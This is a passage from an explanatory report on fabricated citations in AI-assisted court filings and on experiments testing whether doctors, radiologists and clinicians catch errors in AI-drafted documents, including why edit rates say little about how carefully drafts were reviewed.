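The decline may be real, but it is probably too early to say how large it is. At the same pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200 cases, but Charlotin will probably find more decisions from those weeks later. Decisions also lag behind the filings they concern. In one Oregon appeal, the opposing lawyers pointed out the fake citations in April 2025, and the court ruled on them in March 2026. A change in how lawyers work this autumn would mostly show up in next year's decisions.

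New entries for American lawyers showed no clear decline by October. The database had 256 such entries from 2026 in late July and 361 by mid-October. That is about 1.4 new entries a day, compared with 1.2 a day earlier in the year, although some may have been older decisions that Charlotin had only recently found.

### Why the count isn't an error rate

Nobody knows how many court filings are AI-assisted, so nobody can calculate their error rate or tell whether it is rising or falling. Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted briefs one year and courts find invented material in 300 of them. The next year, lawyers file 300,000 and courts find it in 450. The count rises by half, while the rate falls from 0.3% to 0.15%.

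Researchers have tried to estimate AI use from the text of filings. *The New Pro Se* (2026) did this for federal complaints by people without lawyers. Among complaints not written on standard forms, those flagged as AI-written had a median citation density about 50% higher than those from before AI. If lawyers' AI-assisted briefs are similar, they have more citations to check than older briefs did. But the software that flags AI writing can be wrong, and these results don't show how many lawyers use AI.

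Opposing lawyers also now have a financial reason to look for fake citations, because courts may order the other side to pay for the time spent exposing them. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) describes an Illinois case in which a firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that found the fakes. An ABA Journal article quoted by Currier (2026) reports that courts have also admonished lawyers for failing to notice or report fakes in their opponents' filings. Both developments could raise the count even if lawyers made no more errors than before.

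Other changes could lower the count. A judge who has seen many fake citations may strike one out without discussing AI, and the decision then wouldn't qualify for the database. The count also depends on how much time Charlotin can spend on it. In December 2025, when five or six new cases were arriving each day, he told Bloomberg Government that the work was starting to feel like too much.

Even published decisions are hard to count consistently. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compared three tallies from early June. Charlotin's tally listed 1,058 American cases. Lexis and Westlaw, the two main commercial research services, put a warning on decisions that discuss fake citations. Lexis had labeled 889 decisions and Westlaw 797. All three tallies omit errors that nobody caught and errors that a court caught but didn't write about.

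Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered." That may be right, given how many documents courts receive, but a low count in the database could also mean that most errors go unnoticed.

### The lawyers and the tools

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn, covers 114 American cases from the database. In each case, a lawyer's filing contained errors that AI had caused or probably caused. The decisions date from June 2023 to October 2025. Pfefferkorn looked up where each lawyer worked and counted 129 firms and government offices, more than the number of cases because some involved more than one.

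| Size of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26–100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
| More than 100 lawyers | 7 | 5.4% |
| Government office | 2 | 1.6% |

Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defendants' lawyers in 31%. The remaining cases, such as bankruptcies, fit neither category.

The table doesn't show whether solo lawyers miss more errors, because it has no comparison group. It is plausible that they do, since a lawyer working alone has no colleague to check citations. But Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so these lawyers might account for most of the cases even if they were as careful as everyone else. Large firms make these errors too. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) mentions hallucinations in filings by prominent firms as recently as April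 2026.

Only 34 of the 114 cases identified the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw's AI tools in six, Anthropic's Claude in five, Microsoft Copilot in four, and Google Gemini and Lexis's tools in three each. A year later, Vaquill found a named tool in 117 of the 587 entries for American lawyers. About 57 of those named ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 named a product made for lawyers.

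ChatGPT's lead may only reflect how many lawyers use it. Products made for lawyers search a legal database before they answer, which reduces fabrication but doesn't stop it. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17–33% for these tools.

### Where the checking failed

In *United States v. Farris*, which the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit decided in April 2026, a court-appointed lawyer had used one of these legal products, Westlaw's CoCounsel, to draft both briefs in an appeal. The briefs cited only real cases, but they contained three invented quotations and misstated what the courts had decided in two of the cases.

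Looking up each case by name would not have revealed the errors, because finding them required reading the decisions and comparing them with the brief. According to Vaquill, the lawyer had left supervision of the AI's output to "staff". The court credited the lawyer's prompt and candid response, but removed the lawyer from the case, refused payment for the appeal and referred the matter for possible discipline.

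The brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, had more safeguards. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes how Richard Rollo of Richards, Layton & Finger drafted and condensed arguments with Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool the firm was piloting. Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training. A junior lawyer and a paralegal checked the citations, and Rollo filed the brief without checking them himself.

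In January 2026, the other side told the court that the brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, Rollo's side filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. In July, the judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 but spared the firm because of its policy and training.

The first review might have failed because nobody knew where to look, but that can't explain the second, since the opponents had just pointed out the problem. Deleting a pair of quotation marks changes no words, so that part of the correction would add nothing to a word-level edit rate.

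In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, the lawyers made much larger changes to equally little effect. Their briefs had cited 15 nonexistent cases and attributed invented quotations to eight real sources. In the amended briefs, they removed the fake citations but kept the statements of law those citations had supported, which the court called a "coverup."

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California lawyer wrote the first drafts, had ChatGPT "enhance" them, and ran the results through other AI programs to look for errors. Twenty-one of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. The lawyer admitted filing the enhanced version without reading it.

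Several lawyers may sign a filing without all of them reading it. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a lawyer used a law firm's own AI platform to draft motions that cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. Two other lawyers signed the motions without reviewing them, and the court fined all three.

Judges also sign documents that contain these errors. Senator Chuck Grassley criticized two federal judges for publishing faulty rulings, Bloomberg Government reports. One of them, Julien Neals of New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in 2025 after a lawyer pointed out errors in it. Neals told Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT for research and that the court had published a draft by mistake. By his account, the draft had not gone through the usual review.

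A Scottish employment tribunal corrected a December 2025 judgment after readers questioned some of its quotations. The tribunal denied that AI was the cause, and Charlotin marks the use of AI in the case as alleged.

### Fake cases and overstated ones

In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson sort wrong citations into five types. They planted errors of each type in excerpts from legal briefs and tested whether AI models could find them. The table shows the results for GPT-5, now an old model, when it could search legal databases and the web.

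| Error | What a checker needs | Share found by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A database of cases | 100% |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | A database of cases | 97.1% |
| The quotation isn't in the case | The text of the decision | 82.6% |
| The case doesn't support the claim | The text of the decision | 84.0% |
| The page number is wrong | The official page numbers | 18.2% |

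The figure for page numbers is low because free databases often leave them out. The 84% for misrepresented cases is surprisingly high, but it may not apply to real briefs, because a planted misrepresentation can be more blatant than the exaggerations a lawyer would overlook. These figures also leave out false alarms, which matter because most of the citations such a tool would check are correct.

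A wrong citation in a modern brief doesn't prove that AI wrote it, because some are ordinary typing errors. The excerpts came mainly from briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and GPT-5 found more than ten genuine typing errors in them that the lawyers had missed, such as a volume number of 216 that should have been 276.

A lawyer can usually identify a fake case in a minute or two by searching for its name in a legal database and getting no result. This check failed in 2023 because the *Mata* judge attached one of the invented decisions to the sanctions order, and both Westlaw and Lexis copied its full text into their databases. They removed it within days.

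An overstated case is much harder to detect. For example, a brief might cite a decision that a landlord broke a particular lease by entering without notice as support for a rule that landlords must always give notice. The case is real, the reference is correct, and any quotation may be accurate, so a checker has to read the decision and judge how far its reasoning extends. Reviewers may also disagree about whether the sentence is an error, because lawyers routinely present cases in the way that best suits their clients. A judge who finds the argument unconvincing can reject it without asking whether AI wrote it, in which case the overstatement will never enter the database.

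The entries suggest that courts seldom catch misrepresented material unless the filing also contains a fabrication. Of 50 entries dated December 3–15, 2025, 41 involved a fabricated source, usually a case. Misrepresented material appeared in 22, and 21 of these also involved an invented source or quotation. This overlap is partly because bad drafts tend to contain several kinds of error. But when a court can't find a cited case, it probably also reads the rest of the brief more closely. A brief with only real cases and accurate quotations may not get that scrutiny.

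The recent decline in the database's count may overstate any drop in errors. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem now often involves false quotations or false statements of law. If better models invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, the count will fall faster than the number of errors.

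Checking the law in a brief also won't catch invented facts. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a brief that contained police testimony made up by ChatGPT, an error that a reviewer would need the trial record to catch.

### Counting errors without waiting for a court

Experiments can avoid the problem of unnoticed errors by checking every document. Liu and colleagues gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The error rate fell sharply between GPT-3.5 and early versions of GPT-4o, but didn't keep falling. For GPT-5.1, it was 6.57%. At that rate, a lawyer who filed a draft with 20 citations without checking them would have about a 74% chance of filing at least one bad citation, or less if errors cluster in some drafts. Newer or paid models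 may do better.

These figures describe drafts that no lawyer had reviewed. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) examined finished work instead. They randomly assigned law students to complete six legal tasks with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, which searches legal sources before answering. Both tools improved the quality of the work. Students who used Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as those without AI, while o1-preview introduced some. The tool therefore affected how many errors remained in the finished work. Practicing lawyers may check more carefully than students because they risk a fine or suspension.

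## Experiments with drafts that contain known errors

Researchers can plant errors in a draft, give it to a professional to edit, and check which errors remain. Because they know where every planted error is, they can calculate the correction rate by counting how many were fixed. Outside these experiments, courts, patients and opposing lawyers find retained errors by chance.

A correction rate doesn't measure how the draft affected the finished document, because a doctor who leaves bad advice in a drafted reply might have given the same advice without a draft. To measure that effect, researchers also need doctors who answer the same message from scratch.

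### What a good experiment needs

A complete design has three arms, or groups of documents produced under different conditions. Professionals write from scratch in the first arm, edit a correct draft in the second, and edit the same draft with a planted error in the third. All three arms use the same cases.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Correct draft and from scratch | How much a good draft helps |
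| Faulty draft and from scratch | How much a bad draft harms, beyond the mistakes people make anyway |
| Faulty draft and correct draft | The effect of the planted error, since the rest of the draft is identical |

Estimating how many errors a draft causes requires a comparison group that writes without it. Suppose 20 doctors edit a drafted reply that overlooks signs of a blood clot, and 14 send it without a warning. The draft accounts for only about two of those 14 misses if 12 of 20 other doctors also overlook the clot when they write from scratch, but for about 12 if only two of the others overlook it.

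Random assignment keeps careful doctors and easy cases from ending up mostly in one arm of the study. Doctors would remember a case if they worked on it three times, so researchers often rotate the assignments. One doctor writes the reply to the first case from scratch and edits a draft reply to the second, while a colleague does the reverse. Blind scoring matters because graders who know a draft was faulty will look harder for its error.

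The overall effect of drafts depends on how many of them are faulty:

change in errors per document = (1 − p) × effect of a correct draft + p × effect of a faulty draft

Here p is the share of drafts that are faulty, and both effects are relative to writing from scratch. In a hypothetical example, doctors make 0.3 errors per document from scratch, 0.1 with a correct draft and 0.8 with a faulty one. The effects are −0.2 for correct drafts and +0.5 for faulty ones, so drafts reduce errors overall as long as fewer than 29% of them are faulty. Researchers would conclude that drafts do harm if they planted errors in half of them, but that drafts help if they planted errors in a tenth. Researchers should therefore report the effects of correct and faulty drafts separately, so that a hospital can apply its own value of p.

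Such experiments also need many documents. If an error appears in 20% of documents written from scratch and 40% of those based on faulty drafts, researchers need about 80 documents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They need more if each doctor contributes several documents, because documents by the same doctor tend to be similar.

None of the following experiments on drafts meets all these requirements.

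### Four faulty replies to patients

The best-known experiment is by Biro and colleagues (2025), from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory. They asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted replies to invented patient messages. Four drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

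- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, whom the draft treated as having a stomach bug

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians who reviewed four faulty drafts missed the errors in two-thirds of them on average. At least 13 of the physicians missed each error. Only one corrected all four drafts, so the other 19 each "sent" at least one reply containing an error.

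Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft must have edited the reply and still left the error in. Only five physicians caught the problem in the draft about the sick child, so at least six edited that reply without noticing the emergency. A hospital that rechecked only unedited replies would have missed all of these edited ones.

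Fox and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that physicians catch omissions about as often as factual errors. But the experiment used only four faulty drafts, so the similarity may simply reflect which errors the researchers chose. A more obvious emergency or a subtler misspelling could have changed the result.

The experiment directly measured whether review removed the errors, and in this simulation it usually didn't. It can't show how many of the errors in the final replies were caused by the drafts, because no group of physicians wrote replies from scratch. Some of the physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis when answering the message themselves, and some might have known only the old vaccination advice. The 14 other drafts can't serve as a comparison because they answered different messages.

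The faulty replies probably caused some of the misses, judging by experiments on AI advice rather than drafts. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes a survey of 259 clinicians who made treatment decisions with and without AI predictions. Inaccurate predictions made them significantly less accurate than they were alone and increased both overtreatment and undertreatment. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations also reduced accuracy below the unaided level.

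### Three readers and 59 CT reports

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* tested drafts of a longer and more technical document, the chest CT report. One radiologist and two residents reported 20 scans, half by editing a draft and half by editing a standard template for a normal scan. They alternated between the two methods, so each scan had reports of both kinds, from different people.

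GPT-4 produced the simulated drafts by inserting the findings from each scan's original report into the template and, for half the scans, adding one to three errors, such as a false or missing finding. The reporting software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, correct or not.

| | Template | AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 29 | 30 |
| Median time | 573 seconds | 435 seconds |
| Clinically significant errors per report | 0.38 | 0.27 |
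| Approximate total of such errors | 11 | 8 |

The drafts cut the median time by 24%, though one reader's average time rose from 947 to 1,015 seconds. The difference in errors wasn't statistically significant. Judging by the reported spread, the true effect of the drafts could plausibly be anything from 0.45 fewer errors per report to 0.23 more, a 60% increase, so the study is far too small to show that drafts are safe.

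The study's evidence on faulty drafts is even weaker. Only about 15 of the reports started from one. The researchers say these didn't differ significantly from the template reports, but they give no separate error count. If the faulty drafts had an average of two planted errors, the readers saw about 30 of them, and the finished reports contained only about eight significant errors from any source. The readers therefore probably removed most of the planted errors, unless many were too minor to count or the radiologist who checked the reports missed them.

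That would be a much better result than the physicians' one-third, but the readers' task gave them advantages. They had the scan in front of them and spent about seven minutes on each report. The highlighting also marked every false finding that GPT-4 had added, though it couldn't mark findings that GPT-4 had left out.

The template arm also starts from a draft. A template that states "no pleural effusion" is wrong whenever the patient has fluid around the lungs, and a reader who forgets to change that line leaves the same kind of error as one who accepts a draft with a missing finding. The study therefore compares two kinds of draft, and readers who dictated the whole report might make fewer or more errors than with either.

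Four of the seven researchers work part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which one of them co-founded.

### Doctors' own replies compared with their edited ones

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Researchers can look for it without planting errors by checking whether a doctor's edited reply is closer to the AI draft or to what the same doctor wrote unaided.

In *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) studied six radiation oncologists in Boston. (This is not the Chen who studied discarded drafts at Stanford.) Each oncologist first answered 26 invented messages from cancer patients in their own words, then edited GPT-4's replies to the same messages.

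The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. Two physicians also sorted the content of all the replies into 10 categories, such as telling the patient to come in urgently or explaining how to manage a symptom at home. The mix of content in the edited replies didn't differ detectably from the mix in the drafts (p = 0.81), but it clearly differed from the mix in the oncologists' own replies.

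The drafts told patients to come in, or said what the doctor would do next, less often than the oncologists did, and more often taught patients to look after themselves. If the edited replies followed the drafts on these points too, some patients would have received weaker instructions than the same doctor had given them unaided. The published comparison covers all the categories together, so it doesn't establish this for any one of them.

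Some of the resemblance probably has a harmless cause. An oncologist who types "please come in today" leaves out an explanation because it isn't worth the time to type, not because the patient shouldn't get one. If the draft already includes an explanation, the oncologist has little reason to delete it.

The oncologists also agreed more with each other on the content of replies after seeing the drafts, with average kappa rising from 0.10 to 0.52. Chen and colleagues present this consistency as a possible benefit, but two people who edit the same draft will also share any mistakes they both leave in it. In 11 of 156 assessments, the oncologists judged that a draft could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and in one that it could cause death, mostly because the draft got the urgency wrong. The published letter doesn't include a count of how many of these problems their edits removed.

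The order of the tasks may have weakened the anchoring, because every oncologist had worked out an answer before seeing the draft. In a clinic the draft usually comes first, so doctors might stay even closer to it.

The Indian study of eye surgeons by Sharma and colleagues had a better from-scratch comparison. The researchers rotated the questions among three groups of surgeons, so each of a question's three answers came from a different group. Harmful ratings were rare, with 14 for answers written from scratch, seven for those edited directly and five for those edited by instructing the model.

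The researchers planted no errors, and most of the drafts were sound. In terms of the three-arm design, the study therefore mainly compares correct drafts with writing from scratch. It had no separate scores for the unedited drafts, so it can't show how much the surgeons' edits contributed.

The amount of editing in the study also depended on the editing tool. The surgeons changed 24% of the drafts when they could edit the text directly and 35% when they had to tell the model what to change. Instructing the model was slower, with an average of 85 seconds for each changed answer compared with 50 seconds for direct editing, and some answers took seven rounds.

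When the surgeons asked the model to make edits, it carried out the instruction wrongly in five cases, for example by deleting the second sentence instead of the third. The software highlighted each change, which helped the surgeons notice these errors. When the surgeons edited the answers directly, they introduced mistakes in grammar, punctuation or tone into nine of them.

### Discharge notes

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested drafts of the notes that emergency doctors write when a patient goes home. Six physicians at a hospital in Seoul wrote notes for the same 50 past cases by hand. After an hour's break, they edited drafts for those cases in a different order. The median time fell from 69.5 seconds by hand to 32 seconds with drafts, although some of the saving may have come from having seen the cases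 an hour earlier.

Three other emergency physicians scored the handwritten notes, the unedited drafts and the edited drafts from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which.

| | From scratch | Unedited draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

Editing made the drafts shorter and, by these scores, slightly less complete and less correct. The loss of correctness is doubtful because the evaluators saw each unedited draft six times, once for each physician, and may have begun to recognize it. When Song and colleagues used just the first rating of each case, editing significantly changed only conciseness. The evaluators also agreed poorly on what was correct.

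As in Boston, the edited notes resembled the drafts more than they resembled the physicians' own notes. Their average score on ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE, was 0.83 against the draft and 0.69 against the physician's own note. One physician's edited notes, however, were about equally close to both.

Song and colleagues then checked the 50 drafts for errors and found six omissions and one hallucination. The hallucination described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced.

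Six physicians wrote about each of the six cases from scratch, and 21 of those 36 notes left out the same fact as the draft. Without these notes for comparison, a reader might have blamed the software for every omission. Song and colleagues conclude that the missing facts were mostly unimportant.

The other 15 handwritten notes did include the fact missing from the draft, so they offered a good test of anchoring. If the same physicians left that fact out when they edited the draft, the draft had made their notes worse. Song and colleagues checked the edited notes for the hallucination but don't report whether the physicians restored the omitted facts.

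### Summaries with the source alongside

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, used errors that a model had made naturally. Llama 3.3 summarized mock consultations and hospital stays, and GPT-5 listed the important facts that each summary left out and the sentences that the source didn't support. Three clinicians, all co-authors, then reviewed 25 documents each. For a random half of the reviews, software marked likely omissions in the source text and likely hallucinations in the summary.

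The conditions for review were close to ideal. The clinicians had the complete source, knew that their task included finding missing facts, and spent an average of more than 11 minutes on each document. Without the marks, they still found only 50% of the omissions on GPT-5's list. The three clinicians' individual rates were 70%, 63% and 20%.

The list is open to dispute. Clinicians highlighted about 33 sentences per review as important and missing, but only 15% of those sentences were on the list. They may have had a broader idea of what a summary should contain, in which case some of the "missed" omissions were differences of opinion.

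With the marks, clinicians found 60% of the omissions themselves, a rise that could be due to chance. Bedi and colleagues emphasize a larger figure of 79%, which includes every omission the software marked, even if the clinician ignored the mark. In an automated check of the edited summaries, editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points whether or not clinicians saw the marks. The software therefore drew clinicians' attention to more missing facts, but they did not add measurably more of them to the summaries.

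Clinicians removed or rewrote 47% of the hallucinated sentences when drafts had no marks and 56% when they did. They were no more likely to change a marked sentence than an unmarked one, so the marks probably didn't cause the increase. One clinician reported rewriting most summaries from scratch. This can remove hallucinations the clinician never noticed, so a count of corrected errors will overstate how well they checked.

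### Why reviewers leave errors in

Researchers usually offer four explanations for retained errors: anchoring, less searching, too much trust and too little time. These explanations are hard to separate because a doctor who trusts a draft may also search less and finish sooner.

Anchoring is consistent with the replies in Boston and the notes in Seoul, but people can stay close to a draft without being persuaded by it. The Indian surgeon who left "one week" in the advice on washing hair still thought it should be two. Another surgeon in that study did worry about being persuaded, saying that such answers "can manipulate our thinking".

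To tell whether doctors tolerate a draft or are persuaded by it, an experiment could give half of them a draft that says one week and the other half a draft that says two, then ask each doctor privately what they recommend. If the replies differ between the groups but the private opinions don't, the doctors are tolerating the draft. If the opinions differ too, the draft has persuaded them. The patient gets the draft's advice either way, but a doctor who tolerates a draft may only need an easier way to edit it, whereas one who has been persuaded might need to write down a recommendation before seeing it.

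People anchor on human advice too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy under both labels. Some apparent overreliance on AI may therefore be an ordinary response to any plausible suggestion.

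One explanation for retained errors is that reviewers may search less when they have AI output, and eye-tracking can test this more directly than it can test other explanations. The best recent evidence concerns AI marks on mammograms, not drafted reports. In a 2026 study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, 10 readers interpreted 60 cases unaided and then again six weeks later with a program that marked suspicious areas. When the program failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% unaided to 39%.

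The readers' eye movements barely changed on those cases. They made 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, and the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Changes of 4–6% seem too small to explain why they missed almost half the cancers they had been finding. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the program hadn't marked it. However, these averages could hide a large drop in attention to the area containing the cancer.

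False marks did not cause the same harm. On healthy mammograms that the program had marked, readers correctly judged 39% to be normal, up from 21% unaided. They could examine a false mark and reject it, but had nothing to examine when a mark was missing. Similarly, when researchers withheld the inaccurate predictions from the 259 clinicians, overtreatment returned to its unaided level but undertreatment stayed above its own, perhaps because clinicians took the lack of a prediction as reassurance. A draft that omits a symptom might reassure its reader in the same way.

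*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives some support for the role of **trust**. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
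|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions. The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions presumably raised the figures in the first column while wrong ones lowered those in the second. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of trust, because every radiologist saw the 10 correct suggestions first. Testing that effect would require giving some radiologists incorrect suggestions early on and comparing the two groups.

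In the patient-message experiment, most physicians missed most of the errors. Afterward, 90% of the physicians said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use. Too few were skeptical to tell whether the trusting physicians missed more errors than the skeptical ones. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many sound drafts made physicians less vigilant.

If they are right, experiments may make review look better than it is in practice. Errors appeared in 22% of the drafts in that experiment and in half of the radiology cases, but physicians at Davis found a serious problem in only about 5% of their real drafts. Reviewers who rarely see errors may stop expecting them. But a doctor in a clinic often knows the patient and will face the consequences of a mistake, and simulations don't reproduce either condition.

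**Time pressure** is a plausible cause of missed errors, but it is largely untested because none of these experiments randomly gave some reviewers less time than others. It can't be the only cause, since the clinicians who spent 11 minutes on each summary still missed half of the listed omissions. Quick reviews can also catch errors. Five of the six physicians in Seoul removed the invented splint, although they typically spent about half a minute on a note.

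How hard an error is to check may matter more than how much time the reviewer has. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. The physicians in Seoul could recognize an unperformed procedure from the case record. Time pressure would probably interfere less with catching an error like that than with catching omissions or errors that the doctor has to look up elsewhere. Researchers could test this by randomly varying both the time limit and whether the reviewer has the source on screen.

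## What an edit rate can and cannot show about oversight

Review protects readers when the reviewer finds the draft's errors and removes them. A simple model shows how much of an edit rate comes from that work:

expected edit rate = (errors in the draft × probability of correcting each one × words per correction + other words changed) ÷ words in the document

The "other words" are those the reviewer restyles, cuts, moves or adds for reasons unrelated to the draft's errors. With ambient scribes, they probably make up most of the total, since Cho and colleagues describe clinicians as mainly compressing and organizing the drafts.

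Suppose two doctors review the same 300-word note. It contains four errors, and each takes three words to correct.

| | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 1 | 4 |
| Words changed to correct errors | 3 | 12 |
| Words restyled | 27 | 18 |
| Edit rate | 30 ÷ 300 = 10% | 30 ÷ 300 = 10% |
| Errors left in the signed note | 3 | 0 |

A hospital that knows only the edit rate can't tell these doctors apart, because it has one equation with three unknowns: the number of errors, the probability of correction and the number of other words.

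Real drafts are harder to judge than this one because they seem to contain fewer errors. Physicians at Davis reported 142 problems in 356 drafts, or 0.4 per draft. If each correction changed three words, correcting every problem would account for an average of 0.4 percentage points of a 300-word note's edit rate. At 10 words per correction, it would account for 1.3 points. The median edit rate there was 9.0%, and rates commonly ranged from 2.5% to 21.9%. If the physicians had stopped correcting errors but kept restyling, the change would have been easy to miss within that variation.

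A low edit rate is more informative than a high one because it limits how many errors the doctor could have corrected. A correction nearly always changes at least one word, so a doctor who changed three words corrected at most three errors. A high edit rate doesn't show that the doctor corrected any errors, because a doctor can rewrite half a note and leave every error in it.

The model treats correcting and restyling as unrelated, but both require reading the draft. If careful readers also restyle more, the edit rate could still be a rough guide to how well reviewers check drafts.

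### Whether heavier editing removes more errors

Translation provides the best test, because researchers there have graded individual changes. In the 24 abstracts that both groups corrected in Minder and colleagues' study, the subject experts made 417 changes and fixed 255 errors, while the translators made 302 changes and fixed 194. The experts made 38% more changes and fixed 31% more errors, so the amount of editing was a good guide to how many errors each group fixed.

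It was a worse guide when the quality of the drafts varied. The translators' average HTER was 7.1% for drafts from DeepL, the best of the three translation systems, and 10.6% for drafts from eTranslation, the worst. Despite the extra editing, their finished versions of the eTranslation drafts scored fairly low. The experts' HTER also rose, from 13.8% to 24.4%, but the poor drafts didn't seem to lower the quality of their finished text. Both groups edited bad drafts more, and only one of them edited enough. (The HTER figures cover all 337 texts in the study, and the quality scores only those 24.)

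Smaller translation experiments have produced conflicting results on whether heavier editing leaves fewer errors. In the 2016 study of nine translators, those who edited more tended to leave fewer faulty sentences. But among the Italian groups in the highlighting experiment, the two that edited most left the most major errors.

Medical evidence is more limited. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* reports that in simulated consultations, physicians' edits improved the rated quality of the AI's diagnoses in only four of 60 scenarios and lowered it in 13. The researchers say this could be a form of regression toward the mean, in which unusually high scores tend to fall closer to average when measured again. The physicians also consistently corrected statements the AI had made up, so their edits removed errors that the diagnosis ratings didn't capture.

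No one appears to have published a correlation between the amount of editing and the number of errors removed from real visit notes. Taylor and colleagues are comparing vendors' edit figures with physicians' ratings of the drafts, which could show whether worse drafts get more edits but not whether those edits removed the errors.

### Why an edit rate might fall

Hospitals are most likely to worry about an edit rate when it falls. In the table below, a doctor starts with an edit rate of 10% on a 300-word note, and three changes each reduce it to 9%. As before, each correction takes three words.

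| | Errors in the draft | Errors corrected | Other words changed | Edit rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 2 | 24 | 10% | 2 |
| Better drafts | 2 | 1 | 24 | 9% | 1 |
| Personal templates | 4 | 2 | 21 | 9% | 2 |
| Weaker checking | 4 | 1 | 24 | 9% | 3 |

The signed note gets safer, stays the same or gets more dangerous, and the edit rate is 9% every time.

Personal templates are already in use. Kang and Zhang, who both work at Knowtex, report in *KnowBench* (2026) that the company's scribe learns from each clinician's signed notes and past edits. Software that learns a doctor's preferred headings will save that doctor some typing, even if it gets no better at recording doses.

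Other data can separate these explanations, along with some less obvious ones.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Better drafts | Auditors find fewer errors in unreviewed drafts; edits fall for most doctors right after an update |
| Personal templates | Style edits fall but corrections don't; the fall starts when a doctor turns the feature on |
| Weaker checking | The doctor corrects a smaller share of errors that other people have listed |
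| Longer drafts | The number of words changed per note stays the same |
| More discarded drafts | The use rate falls |
| Doctors saying more aloud | Doctors make fewer ungrounded additions, and the transcripts contain more detail |

The clearest test of whether drafts have improved is to run the same stored recordings through the old and new versions of the software and count the errors in each. Draft length is easier to check and can also affect the edit rate. Progress notes at UCSF grew by about 5%, and if drafts grew as much, the same 30 changed words would make up 9.5% of a note instead of 10%.

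Researchers sometimes choose a reassuring explanation for low edit rates without the data to support it. In the non-randomized trial *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, the average revision count fell from 1.36 to 1.26 among physicians who used AI and from 1.27 to 1.23 among those who didn't. The difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. The researchers suggest that AI neither increased the burden of review nor harmed the documentation. They may be right about the burden, but fewer revisions are poor evidence about the documentation, because physicians who reviewed it less carefully would also have made fewer revisions.

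### The case for monitoring edits

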